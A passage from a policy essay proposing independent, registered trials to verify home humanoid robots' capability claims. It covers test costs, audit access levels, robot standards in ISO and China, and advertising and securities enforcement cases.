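| Evaluators | 90 days for a team of two, at $300 per person per day | $54,000 |
| Robots | Three at $20,000 | $60,000 |
| Recruitment | 1,800 households contacted at $10 each | $18,000 |
| Payments to households | 180 at $100 | $18,000 |
| Van | 90 days at $100 | $9,000 |
| Insurance and breakages | Lump sum | $15,000 |
| Scoring, rechecks and publication | Lump sum | $26,000 |
| Total | | $200,000 |

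With three teams working at once, the visits would take six weeks. A company that can't afford this can make a weaker claim. If its robot's true success rate is 95%, a test in 30 homes that allows up to two failures has an 81% chance of confirming "at least 80%". That test would cost about $50,000 at similar prices and with one robot.

### What each kind of evidence can support

Most claims will never go through all nine steps. Buyers still need to know how far they can trust weaker evidence.

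| Evidence | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Edited video | The body can make the movements shown |
| Uncut video, with the developer's statement of control and number of takes | The robot did the task once, if the statement is true |
| Live attempt in which an outsider changes the scene | The robot did the task once, without a fixed script |
| Developer's own trials, with counts and a success rule | A success rate under the developer's conditions, if the records are honest |
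| Independent trials at one site, with control checked | A success rate at that site for that version |
| Independent, registered trials across sampled sites | The full claim, including where it applies |
| The same, repeated by a second evaluator | The full claim, without relying on one team |

Service records are hard to place in this order because they can reveal rare breakdowns that no affordable set of trials would catch, but they seldom give a success rate for a defined task.

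### Earlier proposals

Jiang and colleagues want anyone who publishes a simulation score to release enough for others to rerun the test, including the trained policy, the code version, the exact commands, the starting scenes, the success-checking code, the computer hardware and the outcome of every trial.

Most of that list also applies to physical trials. A trial in a kitchen has no random seed, and the nearest equivalents to publish are a photograph of the full sink and the robot's serial number. Most developers don't yet provide everything on the list. Jiang and colleagues could run some of their own checks on only a few policies, because most developers don't release both the policy and the script that produced its score.

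Abuelsamen's protocol for robot hands has seven measures, which go beyond success to include robustness to changed conditions, training cost and whether simulated fingers pass through the objects they hold. For claims about unfamiliar objects, it requires 93 different objects to get a margin of error of ten percentage points, for the same reason that the dishwasher test needs many homes. It also includes a check that the released code matches the published description, because the two did not match in eight of the papers Abuelsamen surveyed.

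This protocol is better than the nine steps for researchers who want to know why one method beats another. But none of its seven measures covers human help, and it doesn't specify who should run the trials. An outsider needs to know both to check a company's claim.

Work on auditing AI systems also examines how much access an auditor needs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only give the system inputs and study what it does. Grey-box access adds some internal information, and white-box access covers the whole system, including its weights. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the developer built and tested the system.

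*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit, partly because it provides direct evidence about the specific system. It also notes that AI systems are easy to query repeatedly and that the results reflect how they would behave in practice. Both advantages are harder to get with robots, because each query may require setting up a physical task again, such as refilling a sink with dirty dishes, and the robot under test may have a special software version or a hidden operator.

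For a capability claim, black-box access is enough to measure the success rate. Checking the version and the source of the commands requires a little grey-box access. Finding out whether the policy was trained in the test homes requires outside-the-box access. White-box access matters more for other questions, such as whether the robot has dangerous abilities that ordinary tasks don't reveal.

An evaluator can also start with minimal access. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) notes that outside audits of this kind have produced useful findings and can build pressure for more access. A consumer group that buys one robot and publishes the results of 30 careful trials might well persuade the maker to cooperate on the next test.

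### Standards for humanoids

The main international robot standards deal with safety. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, and ISO 13482 covers personal care robots. ISO has also started work on ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for robots that must actively balance. Research has a similar emphasis. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concerned physical safety and that safety standards lagged behind the technology. Safety certificates are valuable, but they don't show that a robot can perform a task such as loading a dishwasher.

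A few ISO standards do measure performance. ISO 9283 tests how precisely an industrial arm returns to a position, and ISO 18646-3 covers service robots' grip and ability to open doors. Each of these abilities is at most part of a chore. An IEEE study group on humanoids has recommended new standards for classifying them, measuring their stability and making them safe around people.

China has gone much further in setting standards for ability. Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) describes six national standards that take effect on 1 April 2027. They call for a humanoid to succeed at least 90% of the time when grasping rigid objects with one arm, and at least 85% of the time with fragile or easily deformed objects. They also call for it to walk on flat ground at one metre per second or faster. One of the six specifies a shared simulation platform so that companies can take the same virtual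 test.

A 90% grasp rate is less useful in a kitchen than it sounds. A robot with exactly that rate would pick up 20 rigid dishes without a miss only 12% of the time. Even with one retry for each failed grasp, it would pick up all 20 only 82% of the time. E Lei, who heads standards work at the centre that led the drafting on motion control, describes the figures as a minimum.

The standards are voluntary, according to RFID世界网's *首批六项人形机器人国标发布* (2026), and companies helped write them. Science and Technology Daily's *首批人形机器人技术国标立项* reports that the robot maker UBTECH led the work on manipulation. Daimon Robotics also took part, according to Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026). Makers know what is feasible, but they also have a reason to set minimum requirements that their own robots can meet.

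A separate industry standard, YD/T 6770, has been in force since June. According to Economic Information Daily's *加速产业规模化 具身智能标准持续完善* (2026), it sets out how to prepare the test environment, build the task set, run the test and calculate the scores, both in simulation and on real robots. It is the closest of the current standards to a common method for testing ability. Another new standard gives each humanoid a permanent identity number, which would let an evaluator link a result to one machine. The number stays the same when the software changes, so an evaluator would still need a hash of the software.

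More standards are coming. On 16 November 2026 China's industry ministry issued five standards covering the evaluation of intelligence, key components and training, according to 中金在线's *工信部发布5项人形机器人标准* (2026). Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports a draft plan that includes methods for testing and grading capabilities. Securities Times' *人形机器人试验方法系列国家标准编制工作启动* reports that work has also begun on national standards for humanoid test methods.

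### Who could run the tests

Accredited laboratories have the equipment and legal standing, but they mostly test safety and fixed specifications. Consumer organisations have a better model for independence because groups like Consumer Reports buy products in ordinary shops. However, they would need robotics staff, and a $20,000 robot costs much more than a small appliance.

The distributed networks already have trained people. Nguyen and colleagues report a growing fleet of over 100 robots in five countries. They have pledged 10,000 free hours of evaluation to academic labs and partners. At three hours per visit, the 180 dishwasher trials would take about 540 hours of a team's time. The network would have to sample homes at random and recruit evaluators with no ties to any policy under test, but neither change requires new technology.

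Large buyers may be the most realistic first adopters of the protocol. A hotel chain or warehouse operator could make payment depend on a confirmed claim, with the test sites drawn from its own buildings. Insurers have money at stake if a robot breaks things, so they could charge less for one whose claims were recently confirmed.

### Advertising and securities law

Regulators and courts can sometimes punish a false claim, which none of these bodies can do. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before they make them. In 2024 it accused DoNotPay, which had advertised an AI "robot lawyer", of never testing whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000. A maker that advertises that its robot loads a dishwasher successfully nine times in ten should expect a similar demand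 for evidence.

California's case against Tesla shows how slowly such enforcement can move. In July 2022 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles accused the company of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". An administrative judge agreed, and in December 2025 the department adopted that finding and threatened a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licence to sell cars in the state. Tesla avoided the suspension by dropping "Autopilot" from its marketing in California, but it has challenged the finding in court.

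The names suggested that the cars could drive themselves, while Tesla's own instructions required a driver to supervise, so the department didn't need to measure how well the software drove. A regulator would find it harder to settle a dispute over whether a robot succeeds 90% or 70% of the time, and registered trials would help with that.

Securities law applies when a company misleads investors. In 2018 the truck maker Nikola published a video in which its electric truck appeared to drive along a road but was actually rolling down a slope. Nikola agreed in 2021 to pay $125 million to settle with the Securities and Exchange Commission over this and other claims. A jury convicted its founder, Trevor Milton, of fraud in 2022, and President Trump pardoned him in 2025.

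Such cases usually depend on a specific statement about the present. US securities law protects many predictions if the company adds suitable warnings, and courts tend to dismiss vague boasts as sales talk. Musk's "Whatever you can think of, it will do" would be hard to litigate, much harder than "this version succeeds nine times in ten." This gives companies a reason to stay vague.

Regulators could reverse that incentive by presuming that a company has a reasonable basis for an advertised claim while it holds a current "confirmed" verdict for the same version and conditions. A company without such a verdict would have to produce its own evidence on request. No regulator has adopted such a rule for robots.

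### Which developers have taken part

Companies that make robot policies have more of a record in independent tests than companies that sell complete robots. Versions of Physical Intelligence's and Nvidia's policies have been tested on several of the benchmarks, often without the developers submitting anything. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, used released versions of the policies and accessed the general AI models through the makers' ordinary online services.

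Figure, 1X, Tesla and Sunday have apparently never submitted a home robot to a scored independent test. The Wall Street Journal's trial of NEO was useful, but it didn't measure a success rate. Unitree's G1 has been through many trials at RoboColosseum, but it ran other developers' policies, so the results can't confirm or refute Unitree's claims about its own software.

It makes sense for a company to avoid outside tests of its claims while its rivals do the same, because a refuted claim would make headlines and customers rarely ask for a test. If a few strong companies published confirmed claims, buyers would start to wonder about the others. Beijing's subsidy gives companies a more immediate reason to get tested, since it pays up to 500,000 yuan per product and requires an outside test report.

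### Objections to the protocol

The most obvious objection is cost. A company selling thousands of robots can afford the $200,000 dishwasher test, but a home robot may come with a list of 20 chores. Twenty separate tests at these prices would cost almost $2.9 million, even if the same three robots did every test. Evaluators could save a lot by testing several chores on each visit, or only a random selection from the list. Small companies would still be at a disadvantage, and the weaker 30-home claim only partly solves that.

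Developers will also worry about trade secrets. The dishwasher test requires no access to weights, and the published record need not include the detailed movements that a competitor could use to train a copy. But if the robot's policy runs in the maker's data centre, the evaluator can't cut the network, so the verdict would come with weaker evidence about who was controlling the robot.

In homes, openness conflicts with privacy. Nguyen and colleagues blur faces and remove identifying details from their recordings, but a blurred video still shows what someone owns and how they live. The evaluator could publish each outcome with close photographs of the racks, and let only an auditor see the full video. Outsiders would have to trust the auditor about what the photographs don't show, and there is no obvious way to avoid this. A household could ask for its video to be deleted, but the evaluator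 would still count the result.

Training to the test is less of a problem when the test is a random sample of real homes, because a company that prepares for every kitchen in the city has made a better product. The company can still exploit the success rule. For example, its robot could nest all the bowls together, which would put every item in a rack but leave half of them dirty. The evaluator could require the dishes to come out clean, but the result would then depend partly on the dishwasher. Any written rule will probably have a gap like this, so the photographs should be public.

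The hardest objection to this protocol is that a verdict applies to only one version of a system, and the software changes quickly. A verdict should expire after a year at most, or sooner if the maker changes the policy or the hardware. Repeating the full test after every update would be excessive, so the evaluator could run one load in each of 40 homes and require a full retest after five or more failures. This check would trigger a retest 92% of the time if an update cut the success rate from 95% to 80%, and 5% of the time if the rate stayed at 95%.

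However, the short check would catch a fall from 95% to 90% only 37% of the time, so several small declines could go unnoticed. A company that updates its robots every week couldn't run even the short check each time. It could keep a tested version available for customers who want it, as some software companies do, but most buyers will probably install the update.
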